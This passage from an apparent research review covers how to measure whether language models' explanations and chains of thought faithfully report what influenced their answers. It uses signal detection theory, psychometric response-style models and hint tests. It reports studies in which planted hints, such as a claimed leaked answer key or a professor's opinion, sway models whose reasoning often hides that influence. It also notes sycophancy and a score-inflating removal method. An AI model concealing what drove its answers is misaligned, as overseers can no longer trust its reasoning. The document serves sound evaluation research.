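| H − F | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.43 | the model either recognizes a factor or guesses |

The choice between d′ and H − F matters most for very terse or very talkative models. A model with a d′ of 1.48 and a false-alarm rate of 1% would have a hit rate of only 20% and an H − F of 0.19. An evaluator using H − F would conclude that this model was much worse than Model C at identifying what mattered, while one using d′ would conclude that it merely said less. Neither could tell which conclusion is right from a single hit rate and false-alarm rate.

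Son and Bolton (2025), in *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality*, use another one-point estimate, A′, which does not assume normal curves:

A′ = 0.5 + (H − F)(1 + H − F) ÷ [4H(1 − F)]

This version applies when H is at least as large as F and gives 0.83 for both V and C. They scored film recommendations by checking whether the film had the stated feature and whether the user liked such features. On the stricter of their two combined scores, A′ rose from 0.53 for randomly chosen features to 0.97 for the best explanations. But an explanation could pass these checks without naming what drove the recommendation, because the checks concern the film and the user.

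### F-AUROC

F-AUROC, which Siegel and colleagues proposed in 2025, uses several measured points per model. The evaluator prompts a model for explanations of different lengths and plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for each length. The study used five length settings, giving five points. The evaluator then adds points for mentioning nothing (0, 0), mentioning everything (1, 1), and the bottom-right corner (1, 0), and measures the area inside the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

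Results along the hull's straight upper edges are achievable. For example, choosing at random between a "concise" and a "comprehensive" prompt gives rates that lie on the line between the two prompts' points.

A model that stays at one point whatever the prompt asks for has an area of (1 + H − F)/2, which is about 0.72 at both V's point and C's. A model that can reach both points has an area of 0.81, and one that can also reach B's point has 0.83. The area under the smooth curve through all three points is 0.85.

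All these hypothetical models have the same d′, so F-AUROC also rewards control over length. Siegel and colleagues wanted this, and decided against fitting a smooth curve because it would credit models with points they could not reach and might not rank a model that ignored length instructions below one that followed them. Their choice suits users who want to set the level of detail, but is less suitable for isolating faithfulness, because a low score can come from poor discrimination or from an inability to vary length. Publishing the five points alongside the area would show which was the cause.

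F-AUROC solves the problem of rare influential insertions because it uses only the two rates, and it needs no answer probabilities. With unlimited data, a model whose mentions are independent of influence scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. In a finite sample, it tends to score slightly higher because the hull keeps points that land above the diagonal by chance and ignores those that land below.

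### Scale, accuracy and instruction tuning

Within each family, larger models had higher F-AUROC scores. Every faithfulness metric also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC had the strongest rank correlation with it. Siegel and colleagues suggest that F-AUROC may be less noisy because it is less sensitive to rare insertions and default length. Another possible reason is that more capable models follow length instructions better, which would raise F-AUROC even if their discrimination were the same.

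The ROC plots for Qwen2.5 are evidence that discrimination also improved with model size. When the models answered before explaining, larger versions had higher hit rates at the same false-alarm rate, or fewer false alarms at the same hit rate. Better control over length would not produce that improvement by itself.

Instruction tuning let users vary the length of explanations, but it did not clearly improve the best available combinations of hits and false alarms. Pretrained and instruction-tuned models of the same size often fell at different points on roughly the same curve. In signal detection terms, size seems to have raised d′, while tuning mostly moved c. That would help explain the phi-CCT's mixed results for the two kinds of model.

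These results come from commonsense tasks and from models that newer ones have surpassed. The proprietary models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o mini and five versions of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0. Siegel and colleagues also caution that the trend may not extend to cases where people would disapprove of a model's real reasons.

### Does a push to say more leave d′ unchanged?

The theory helps separate verbosity from faithfulness only if pressure to say more changes c and leaves d′ roughly the same. Researchers have tested this assumption on other judgments by language models.

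The most direct test is in *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026). Six open-weight models judged whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, both before and after the training that turns them into assistants. The prompt gave the percentage of AI-written texts as either 20% or 80%. A higher percentage should make a model more likely to answer "AI" without helping it tell the texts apart.

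Laubrock made 72 comparisons between the two prompts. The criterion, c, moved in 48 of them, always toward "AI". It did not move in the other 24 because the model gave the same answer to nearly every text under both prompts. Only 14 comparisons were free of such saturation. In those, c shifted reliably all 14 times, while d′ shifted reliably in three. The average shift in d′ across the 14 was 0.10.

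This supports the assumption as an approximation, but d′ changed reliably in 28 of all 72 comparisons, far more often than chance would produce at the 95% level. The changes had no consistent direction. Many of the models also discriminated poorly already, so their d′ had little room to fall. Because of this instability, Laubrock averages d′ over both orders of the answer options and compares models only on identical prompts. Faithfulness evaluators could take the same precautions with length instructions.

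Gupta and Tanwisuth studied system prompts that told 13 models how to handle unsafe requests, which is closer to a length instruction. Refusing an unsafe request was a hit, and refusing a safe one was a false alarm. The average c was 0.30 with prompts that emphasized refusal and 0.55 with prompts that emphasized answering, and every model had a lower c with the refusal prompts. Making the instructions more specific also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, while d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

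The type of prompt had some effect on d′, which averaged 2.46 for prompts that emphasized answering and 2.25 for those that emphasized evidence. Differences between models were much larger. An instruction can therefore change discrimination a little, so evaluators should not draw strong conclusions from a small difference in d′ between concise and comprehensive explanations.

Researchers can also move the criterion without changing the prompt. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, examined how 44 open models decide whether an action is warranted. On one benchmark that tests when to use software tools, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had almost the same balanced accuracy (0.65 and 0.64). But gemma-2-9b rarely used the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini used it on most examples, including many where it should not have.

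To compare criteria on a common scale, the researchers wrote questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. They used a fixed rule to score how much closer the action would bring the room to normal, then fitted a curve to how often each model answered yes as this score rose. The curve's slope measured sensitivity, the counterpart of d′, and the score at which the curve crossed 50% measured the criterion. Sensitivity generally rose with model size within a family, much as Siegel's team found for explanations. The criterion did not depend on size in the same way. Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, identical in size, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

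Dong and colleagues then added a direction to the models' internal activations to make them more inclined to act. They also trained four models to imitate their own altered copies, which moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. Training models to give faithful explanations could likewise change both, so researchers should report sensitivity and criterion before and after training.

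The value of a criterion does not show what caused it. When the researchers reversed the wording so that "no" meant "act", they found that the apparent caution of three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B came mostly from a preference for the word "no". Similarly, a low c in an explanation test could come from a habit of restating the question or from a deliberate effort to disclose anything that might have mattered.

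### When the assumption fails

Cacioli found that raising a model's temperature, which controls how random its choice of words is, changed both the area under the curve and the criterion. Three models answered factual questions at seven temperatures. The area under the curve measured how well the probability a model assigned to an answer separated correct answers from wrong ones. It rose by 0.071 to 0.146 between the lowest and highest temperatures, depending on the model and dataset.

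Temperature changed the answers as well as the evidence about them, so the models were not judging the same items at each setting. Length instructions could cause the same problem in chain of thought, because asking for longer reasoning can change the answer and which factors influenced it. Evaluators therefore need to measure influence again at each length. Fixing the answer first and varying only the explanation would be a cleaner test.

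The same study found that the evidence did not have equal spread. Equal spread would give a line with a slope of 1 on a plot of z(H) against z(F), but the slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, and as low as 0.52. If explanations behave similarly, d′ will depend on talkativeness.

Suppose the slope for Model C is 0.6, and C becomes talkative enough to mention half of the factors without influence. Its hit rate would rise from 50% to 81%, short of Model V's 93%, and its d′ would fall from 1.48 to 0.89. Nothing about the evidence would have changed. A measure called d_a allows for this, where s is the slope:

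d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

It gives 1.07 for Model C both before and after the change. But estimating s requires several points per model, so an evaluator with only one hit rate and one false-alarm rate has to assume a value. The five length settings behind F-AUROC would provide enough points, though the estimate would be very uncertain for a model that barely responded to the settings.

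### Sham trials

Every measure here needs a believable false-alarm rate. Introspection experiments get this rate from sham trials, in which researchers ask a model whether they have altered its internal computation when they haven't. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) paired real alterations with shams on eight open-weight models. A model that always reported a change would have a d′ of 0.

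Over 11,216 paired trials, the area under the curve was 0.5007, which is chance level. To check that the test could detect success, Ferrara trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to report such alterations. It classified all 100 altered trials and all 100 shams correctly, for a d′ of 5.15. The d′ for a perfect score depends on the number of trials. With 100 of each kind, the calculation uses 0.995 and 0.005 in place of rates of 1 and 0. With 1,000 of each, the same method would give about 6.6.

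A model can have a d′ of 0 and still have the information. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that could be scored, but its stated confidence separated real alterations from shams with an area under the ROC curve of 0.647. In two models, a simple classifier that read the activations detected the alterations with 75.0% and 95.8% accuracy. Similarly, a model that mentions every factor has a d′ of 0 because its explanation does not convey to a reader which factors mattered, but the model might still rank them correctly if an evaluator asked which mattered most.

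Sham trials also don't remove the bias that arises because altering a model's activations can make it more likely to answer yes in general, as earlier work cited by Ferrara found. Hits would then exceed false alarms even if the model had detected nothing. To control for this, Ferrara's design adds random alterations that disturb the model's output about as much as the real ones, although only one model received a closely matched control. Word-insertion tests similarly need to control for odd-looking words. Comparing influential insertions with equally unusual ones that changed nothing would give a fairer false-alarm rate.

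## What do psychometric models of response style add?

Signal detection theory describes each language model with one d′ and one c per test. Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has models that similarly separate response style from the trait being measured in questionnaires, and they can also allow for differences between items. This would help in faithfulness tests because some factors are easier to mention than others, and a language model may be verbose on one task and terse on another. Researchers have fitted these models to human questionnaires and to language models acting as judges. Applying them to explanations is still a proposal, and none of the faithfulness studies discussed so far fits the full model set out below.

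### Agreeing with everything

Suppose a questionnaire asks people whether they worry a lot, get upset easily and often feel nervous. Someone who says yes to all three questions may be anxious, or may simply tend to say yes. Psychologists call that tendency acquiescence. It is one example of a response style, a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of what the question is.

The psychologist Lee Cronbach described many such tendencies in papers from 1946 and 1950 and called them response sets. According to Samuel Messick's encyclopedia entry *Response Sets*, Cronbach's definition covers any habit or temporary disposition that makes a person answer differently than they would if the same content came in another form. One of these sets, which Messick calls inclusiveness, resembles verbosity even more closely than acquiescence does. When instructions such as "list the activities that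 interest you" set no limit, some people consistently list many things and others few. A prompt that asks a model to explain its answer is similarly open-ended.

Cronbach proposed changing the form of the test, giving clearer directions, or measuring the response set separately and correcting for it. An evaluator could change the form of a faithfulness test by listing the factors and asking the model whether each one mattered. The model's tendency to write at length would then have little effect. But yes-or-no questions encourage acquiescence, and the answers may differ from what the model would tell a user unprompted.

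Cronbach also argued in 1942 that acquiescence makes the false statements in a true-false exam more informative than the true ones. Students who don't know the answer tend to mark "true", so they get the true items right anyway. The same reasoning applies to verbose models. If two models have a c of −1 and d′ values of 1 and 2, their hit rates will be 93% and 98%, but their false-alarm rates will be 69% and 50%. A test that scored only the influential factors would leave out the non-influential ones, on which these models differ most.

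### Balanced keying

Questionnaire designers can counter acquiescence by reversing about half of the statements. Agreement with "I worry about things" indicates anxiety, while agreement with "I keep my cool" indicates its absence. This is called balanced keying. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe each response with the equation

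response = m + k(θ − m) + b + noise

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the person's trait, and b is their bias toward the high end. The key k is +1 for a forward item and −1 for a reversed one.

Suppose Ann and Ben answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Ann is fairly anxious (θ = 4) and has no bias, so she averages 4 on the forward items and 2 on the reversed ones. Ben has average anxiety (θ = 3) and a bias of +1, so he averages 4 on both. On the forward items alone, they would look equally anxious. The trait is the midpoint plus half the difference between the forward and reversed averages, which gives 3 + ½(4 − 2) = 4 for Ann and 3 + ½(4 − 4) = 3 for Ben. The bias is half the sum of the two averages minus the midpoint, which gives 0 for Ann and 1 for Ben.

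The same data can show whether respondents in a group differ mainly in trait or in bias. Differences in trait move the forward and reversed averages in opposite directions, while differences in bias move them in the same direction. If trait and bias are independent, and ρ is the correlation between the two averages across respondents, then bias accounts for (1 + ρ)/2 of the variance between respondents.

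### Foils and over-claiming

Some questions have no natural reverse. A survey that asks people which authors they have heard of can instead include invented ones, called foils. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) used a questionnaire with 150 names, events and other items. It included 30 foils, three in each group of 15, that looked like plausible members of the same category. Respondents rated their familiarity with each item from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6.

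The researchers scored the answers with signal detection formulas, using d′ as one measure of knowledge and a reversed c as a measure of over-claiming. Suppose one person claims to recognize 96 of the 120 real items and 12 of the 30 foils, and another claims 60 real items and 3 foils. The first person claims far more real items but has a lower d′, 1.09 compared with 1.28. Their values of c, before reversal, are −0.29 and +0.64.

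In a preliminary study of 44 students, the knowledge score correlated at 0.48 with an IQ test, and the over-claiming score correlated at 0.40 with how knowledgeable the students thought they were. Both scores were fairly stable over eight weeks, with correlations of 0.76 and 0.80. Students who over-claimed in one subject also tended to do so in others. Reversing the rating scale for one subject did not change this, which suggests that over-claiming is more than a preference for one end of the scale.

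Paulhus and colleagues rejected another common measure of bias, β, because it approaches its neutral value as d′ falls to zero. The logarithm of β equals c × d′, so respondents who answer at random would appear unbiased whether they claimed nearly everything or almost nothing. Faithfulness evaluators should also avoid β, because it would make a model that repeats the whole question look unbiased, and that is the case they most need to detect.

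In a faithfulness test, the foils are factors that don't influence the model's answer. It is harder to be sure that a factor is a foil than that an author is invented, because changing a factor the model did use can also leave the answer the same if another reason supports it. An evaluator could add stricter foils by asking whether the decision depended on a fact that was never in the application. These questions would detect a model that agrees with any suggestion, but they would be less useful for studying unprompted explanations, which seldom mention facts missing from the prompt.

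### A separate intercept for each person

Balanced keying works most simply when every item measures the trait equally well. Factor analysis, which explains many answers by a few underlying traits, allows items to differ. Each item has an intercept, which is its average answer for someone with an average trait, and a loading, which is how strongly the answer depends on the trait. The usual version gives every respondent the same intercepts and loadings. *Random intercept item factor analysis* (2006), by Maydeu-Olivares and Coffman, argues that this may be too restrictive for questionnaires. Their alternative lets the intercept vary between people:

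response = item intercept + person's intercept + loading × trait + noise

A person's intercept raises or lowers all of their answers by the same amount. Suppose three items have average answers of 4, 3 and 2, with loadings of +1, +1 and −1. One person answers 5, 4 and 3, which is one point above average on every item, so the model fits these answers with a personal intercept of +1. Another person answers 5, 4 and 1. These answers differ from the averages by +1, +1 and −1, which matches the loadings, so the model fits them with a trait one point above average. The two people differ only on the reversed item. If all three loadings were +1, no analysis could distinguish a high trait from a high intercept.

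### Splitting a response into stages

Tree models, such as those Ulf Böckenholt described in 2012, treat an answer as a series of smaller decisions. On a five-point scale, a respondent might first decide whether to take a side, then which side to take, and then whether to choose the extreme option. The probability of "strongly agree" is the product of the probabilities of taking a side, then agreeing, then choosing the extreme option.

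Suppose two people each take a side on 80% of statements and agree with 80% of those. When taking a side, the first person chooses the extreme option 90% of the time and the second 10%. The first will answer "strongly agree" 58% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9) and the second 6%, although they hold the same opinions. A simple average of their ratings would mix opinion with the tendency to choose extreme options, while the tree model estimates the two separately.

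### A model of mentions

The same ideas can describe when an explanation mentions a factor. The proposed model is

P(mention) = Φ(s + d·x + b)

where Φ converts standard deviations into a probability, as in signal detection theory. The model's style, s, is how readily it mentions anything. Its discrimination is d. The value of x is +½ if the factor influenced this model's answer and −½ if it did not. The salience of the factor, b, is how readily models in general mention it, with an average of zero.

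For a factor of average salience, the hit rate H is Φ(s + d/2) and the false-alarm rate F is Φ(s − d/2). Converting back to standard deviations gives z(H) = s + d/2 and z(F) = s − d/2. Adding the two equations gives s = ½[z(H) + z(F)], which is −c. Subtracting them gives d = z(H) − z(F), which is d′. Model V therefore has an s of +0.74, Model C has an s of −0.74, and both have a d of 1.48.

The same arithmetic separated Ann's anxiety from Ben's bias. A factor without influence acts as a reversed item, because a faithful explanation should leave it out. The test for groups also applies to models. If s and d are unrelated across models, the covariance of z(H) and z(F) is the variance of s minus a quarter of the variance of d. A positive correlation between hit rates and false-alarm rates would suggest that the models differ more in style than in discrimination. Evaluators could check this without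 new experiments for any set of models whose two rates they have.

### Salience

A model may mention a bankruptcy in a loan application just because it stands out, as odd-looking inserted words do. If a model's d were 0, and b were +0.5 for every influential factor and −0.5 for every other factor, its measured d′ would be 1.

The psychometric model can correct for this only if the same factor influences some models' answers and not others'. If the bankruptcy changed every model's answer, we could not tell from the data whether models mentioned it because it affected their answers or because it stood out. Word-insertion tests can provide this variation, since inserting "greyish" may change one model's answer but not another's. Even then, the psychometric model assumes that a factor stands out equally to all the models being evaluated.

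Salience also affects d′ when it is unrelated to influence. If b is normally distributed with a standard deviation of τ, the d′ calculated from the overall rates is d ÷ √(1 + τ²). With a τ of 1, a model whose d is 2.09 would have a measured d′ of 1.48. On the same test, d′ shrinks by the same proportion for every model, so their order stays the same. But a model could look worse on a test whose factors vary more in salience.

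### Small samples

Fitting all the models together also helps when each has little data. Partial pooling moves each estimate toward the group average, and moves the least certain estimates furthest. Suppose the true values of d for a group of models average 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If Model V's d′ of 1.48 came from 100 factors of each kind, partial pooling would give about 1.30. With ten of each kind, it would give about 1.07, because such a small test is weak evidence that V is unusual.

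Partial pooling also keeps estimates finite when a model mentions every influential factor, without adding half a mention to each count. But it can make an unusual model look ordinary, so evaluators looking for a single untrustworthy model should also see the unpooled figures.

### Uncertain questions

Style can vary from question to question. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 language models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long and told them to answer as concisely as possible. They counted any answer of more than three tokens as verbose. The share of verbose answers ranged from 13.62% for Llama 3 70B to 74.19% for Mistral 7B, and varied between datasets. On all five datasets, the models were more uncertain when their answers were verbose.

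These were answers, and models may behave differently when explaining. But if uncertainty also lengthens explanations, it would confound faithfulness tests, because an inserted word can more easily change an uncertain answer. Suppose half the questions are hard and half are easy. On the hard ones, 20% of insertions change the answer and the model mentions 60% of all insertions. On the easy ones, 2% change the answer and it mentions 20%. Within each group, the model is equally likely to mention an insertion whether or not it changed the answer. Yet over the whole test, its hit rate would be 56% and its false-alarm rate 38%, for a d′ of 0.47.

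A separate intercept for each question would remove this false sign of discrimination. The analysis would then compare influential and non-influential insertions within each question, so the model would get no credit for writing more about everything on some questions. Adding the explanation's length to the equation would be riskier, since an explanation may be long because the model had more to disclose.

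### Elaborating and choosing

A tree model could distinguish a model that seldom gives specific reasons from one that often gives the wrong ones. The first stage would represent whether the explanation cites any specific factors, and the second which factors it cites.

Suppose Model T elaborates half of the time. When it does, it mentions 80% of the influential factors and 20% of the others; otherwise it mentions none. Model U always elaborates, but mentions only 40% of the influential factors and 10% of the others. Both have an overall hit rate of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, so they have the same d′ of 1.03 and the same c. If a question has five influential factors and mentions are independent once a model elaborates, T will mention none of them about 50% of the time, while U will mention none about 8% of the time. An evaluator who planted several factors in each question could tell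 the two models apart.

The distinction matters because the two models need different fixes. If T elaborated every time without changing what it cites when it does, its rates would rise to 80% and 20%, and its d′ to 1.68. The same change wouldn't help U, which already elaborates every time.

### Response styles in language models

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 language models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. On all five traits, the correlation between forward and reversed averages was negative for people (−0.69 to −0.82) and positive for models (+0.61 to +0.81). By the formula above, bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. Five models gave the same number for every item, but excluding them did not change the sign of any correlation.

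Meyer and colleagues also examined 24 measures of willingness to take risks, including choices between lotteries. Across all 29 measures, the models' answers were less consistent when more of the items were reversed (r = −0.95). On measures with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha, a standard index of consistency, ranged from 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would usually take as good evidence that the items measure the same trait. On balanced measures, consistency fell to around zero. Some models preferred high numbers and others low ones, so a general eagerness to agree with users does not explain the biases.

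Part of the explanation may be that items such as "I like to go to parties" mean little for a language model. *Psychology and Methodology of Response Styles* observes that response sets have more influence the harder it is for a respondent to answer from the content. By the same reasoning, if a model has little access to what influenced its answer, style will largely determine what its explanation mentions, and differences between models' hit rates will mostly be differences in style.

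Larger models had only slightly less bias, and the trend was not statistically significant for any trait. The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude and GPT-5.4, had less bias than the open models but generally more than people did. More capable models may therefore need less correction for style, but evaluators can't assume they need none.

Reversed items can also change how models rank. *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested how well models could imitate respondents to a survey in which 13 of the 68 items were reversed. The human answers to those items were already reversed, so the paper revised an earlier study's scoring to reverse the models' answers too before comparing them, which changed the ranking of the models.

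### A bias toward "no"?

The direction of a response style is easy to get wrong. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) asked five models questions about legal texts, first with two options to choose from and then in yes-or-no form. In English, the models chose the second option 31% to 203% more often when it became "no". Braun also asked the models whether they agreed or disagreed with a statement, and concluded that in English they lean toward "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. There was no clear pattern in German or Polish.

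Balanced keying gives a different result for the same English answers. A model that answers only from the content should say "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so its "yes" rate across the two should be 50%.

| Model | "Yes" when asked if it agrees | "Yes" when asked if it disagrees | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67% | 59% | 63% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | 60% |
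| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | 64% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 92% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | 49% |

Four of the models lean toward "yes", and GPT-4o barely leans either way. Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers with how often each model had chosen the second option in the original question. But "no, I don't disagree" corresponds to the first option. A preference for whichever option came first in the original question could also explain some of the change.

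An evaluator who asks a model whether a factor influenced its answer should word the question both ways, for example "Did the applicant's age affect your decision?" and "Was your decision independent of the applicant's age?" Otherwise, a tendency to answer "yes" or "no" regardless of the question could be mistaken for openness or reticence.

### Asking a model how verbose it is

Evaluators might hope to measure a model's style by giving it a questionnaire about verbosity. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about behaviour specific to language models, such as adding unrequested disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five consistent factors, including verbosity.

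A model's verbosity score hardly predicted how many words it wrote in response to ordinary prompts (r = 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.23 to 0.47). The score's correlation with human ratings of verbosity was higher, at 0.40, but the interval again included zero. A sample of 25 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Still, the score predicts verbosity too weakly to replace s, which evaluators can estimate directly from what models mention.

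Contreras used word counts mainly as an outside check on the questionnaire. One analysis also controlled for length and formatting, and models' descriptions of their own responsiveness still correlated at 0.67 with judges' ratings, so longer text alone does not explain the link. But controlling for length does not separate style from discrimination, because the questionnaire has no foils.

### Item response models of judges

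Item response theory estimates properties of respondents and items together, such as each student's ability and each question's difficulty in an exam. Researchers have applied it to judges, which also have response styles.

Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, studied panels of judges that choose between two answers, A and B. Their model is the closest of these to the mention model:

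log-odds of choosing A = a·q + b + δ + κ + noise

In the model, q is the panel's shared preference for answer A on an item, a is how strongly a judge responds to that preference, and b is the judge's general lean toward A. Changing the prompt or swapping the order of the answers shifts all judges by δ and each judge by a further individual amount, κ. The model uses partial pooling to keep these estimates from becoming extreme.

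They then used the fitted model to predict which majority votes were wrong. On Chatbot Arena, a set of human preferences between chatbot responses, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong 34.3% of the time. Among the half of items that the method rated least risky, the error rate was 19.5%, compared with 22.2% for the best of four simpler methods.

The model infers q from the judges themselves, so if they all prefer longer answers, it cannot detect that bias and will treat it as part of the consensus. The mention model avoids this problem because it gets x from a separate test of each factor's influence.

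In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) modelled LLM judges that give ratings. For each version of a prompt, they estimated how sharply the ratings distinguished good text from bad, and how good a text had to be to earn each score. They assumed that the quality of the text stayed the same when they added typos or line breaks to the prompt or replaced a few words with synonyms, so if the estimates for a judge changed, the judge was reacting to the prompt's wording or formatting.

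None of the seven judges met the researchers' consistency standards on every criterion. GPT-4o mini rated the relevance of summaries consistently, with a variation of 4% between prompts, but its fluency ratings had a variation of 60%. Although these judges are no longer the best available, the method would work on newer ones. It could also help with evaluating explanations, since each judge applies its own threshold for what counts as a mention, and a lenient judge would make every model look more verbose.

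### When style changes with the prompt

One objection to a style term is that a model has no fixed style. An instruction to be "very concise" can make a verbose model terse. Psychologists have similarly disputed whether people have lasting styles. Messick distinguished temporary response sets from lasting ones, and he and Douglas Jackson proposed reserving "response style" for the lasting kind. But a 1962 report, *Acquiescence and Social Desirability Response Sets, Item Characteristics, and Conformity*, found that the sets it studied generalized little across content or item formats.

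The evidence on language models is also mixed. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was stable within a questionnaire, but less stable between questionnaires and behavioural tasks. Contreras found that models' rankings on direct statements were unrelated to their rankings on multiple-choice scenarios about the same behaviours, with an average correlation of −0.07.

The objection shows that one test is not enough to call a model "verbose". Evaluators can still correct for style, because s only has to describe how readily the model mentioned factors in that test. They can extend the equation as Ba and colleagues did for judges, with one term for how a length instruction affects models in general and another for how each model departs from that. Discrimination may need similar terms, because instructions sometimes change it too.

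Evaluators can then measure whether a model's style is stable across tasks. Suppose one model's values of s on three tasks are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and another's are −0.6, −0.8 and −0.7. It would be reasonable to call the first model talkative and the second terse. If the values were instead 0.8, −0.5 and 0.1 for one model and −0.3, 0.9 and −0.2 for the other, both would average 0.13, and neither description would fit. Evaluators then could not use a false-alarm rate from one task to correct a hit rate from another, so they would need to include foils in every task and under every length instruction.

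## When a model mentions a planted hint, does that show the hint's influence?

According to Zaman and Srivastava, most claims that chain of thought is unfaithful rely on one kind of experiment, the hint test. It plants a cue in the prompt and checks whether the model's reasoning mentions that the cue influenced its answer. But a mention is weak evidence of influence unless the evaluator also knows how often the model mentions cues that didn't influence its answer, and the usual score doesn't account for that rate.

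### How the test works

*Lie to Me* followed a typical procedure. The study asked each model a multiple-choice question without a hint and recorded the answer, then asked again with a hint pointing to a randomly chosen wrong option. If the model switched to that option, the study treated the hint as influential, and a classifier decided whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Answers that stayed the same or moved to some other option dropped out. The score is

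hint-test score = swayed answers whose reasoning admits the hint ÷ all swayed answers

There were six types of hint. One said that a Stanford professor believed the answer was, for example, B. Another told the model that it had chosen B in an earlier conversation. Others put B in a metadata tag labelled as the answer key, said that an automated grader expected B, or claimed that B came from unauthorized access to the answer key. The sixth type added no text and moved the wrong option to the top of the list.

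These types come from Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), whose *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* is the standard reference for hint tests. *Lie to Me* reports their finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. They also found that unfaithful chains of thought tended to be longer than faithful ones.

That last finding compares different answers, and a model may write most when it has to argue its way to a wrong option. The finding doesn't show whether the same model would mention more hints if a prompt or a training method made it write more, so verbosity could still help a model's score.

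The score also varies a lot for a single model. *Lie to Me* reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that this differs from other results because its hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and its classifier used a broader definition of acknowledgment. It also cites a logic-puzzle study by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

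### No penalty for false alarms

Like the Counterfactual Test, the hint test scores models by hit rate, with no penalty for false alarms. A model that restated every prompt, including the hint, could score 100% if the classifier counted the restatement as an admission of using the hint.

*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) proves that a model can also reach 100% without disclosing hints more often. A program checks whether the explanation acknowledges the hint's influence. If it doesn't, the program deletes the hint and asks the question again. A deterministic model then returns to its original answer, so the case no longer counts as swayed. If a hint sways 40 answers and the explanations acknowledge this in ten, the program would raise the score from 25% to 100% by removing the other 30 from the denominator. Users benefit because the hint no longer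 affects those 30 answers, but the number of disclosures is still ten. Evaluators should therefore report how often hints sway a model as well as how often its explanations acknowledge that influence.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, considered the objection that reasoning models might mention a cue whether or not it changed the answer. In an early attempt to count these false alarms, they calculated precision, the share of mentions that accompanied a switched answer. On one cue, DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 63.0%, so more than a third of its mentions came when the cue had not switched the answer. It mentioned that cue in 59.4% of the answers that did switch, compared with 0% to 34.1% for six other cues.

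Precision is hard to interpret alone because it depends on how often the cue switches answers. If this cue switched half the answers, the two figures would imply a false-alarm rate of 35%. If it switched a fifth of them, the rate would be 9%. The study compared models by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and hit rate, which also depends on how often the cue switches answers. DeepSeek-R1's F1 on this cue was 61.1%. A model that always mentioned the cue would get 67% if the cue switched half the answers, and 33% if it switched a fifth.

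### Three classifiers and the same answers

Even the hit rate depends on what counts as an admission. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three classifiers to the 10,276 answers swayed by hints that 12 open-weight models gave in *Lie to Me*. The simplest searched for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested", and found admissions in 74.4% of cases. The second ran the same search, then had three language models decide the cases without a match by majority vote, and found admissions in 82.6%. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer and found admissions in 69.7%.

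The pipeline can't score lower than the pattern search, because its panel can add admissions but never remove one. A long trace can therefore pass through either the pattern search or the panel. But the panel received only 4,000 characters of each trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. The median trace from OLMo-3-7B-Think was nearly four times as long, so the panel would have missed many admissions outside that excerpt. Length can raise or lower a score, depending on how the classifier processes the trace.

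The 74.4% figure also needs some caution. Young's pattern-search results for the separate hint types average out to about 82%, almost the same as the pipeline. The other two classifiers' totals do match their results by hint type:

| Hint | Pipeline | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata tag | 60.4% | 69.9% |
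| Unauthorized answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| Automated grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

The professor's opinion, which tests for sycophancy (a tendency to defer to others' views), produced the largest gap. Among 2,034 answers, 883 counted as faithful only under the pipeline and 2 only under Sonnet. The two classifiers agreed on 56.5% of the answers, but random labels assigned at each classifier's overall rates would have agreed on 53.7%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore (56.5 − 53.7) ÷ (100 − 53.7), or 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement.

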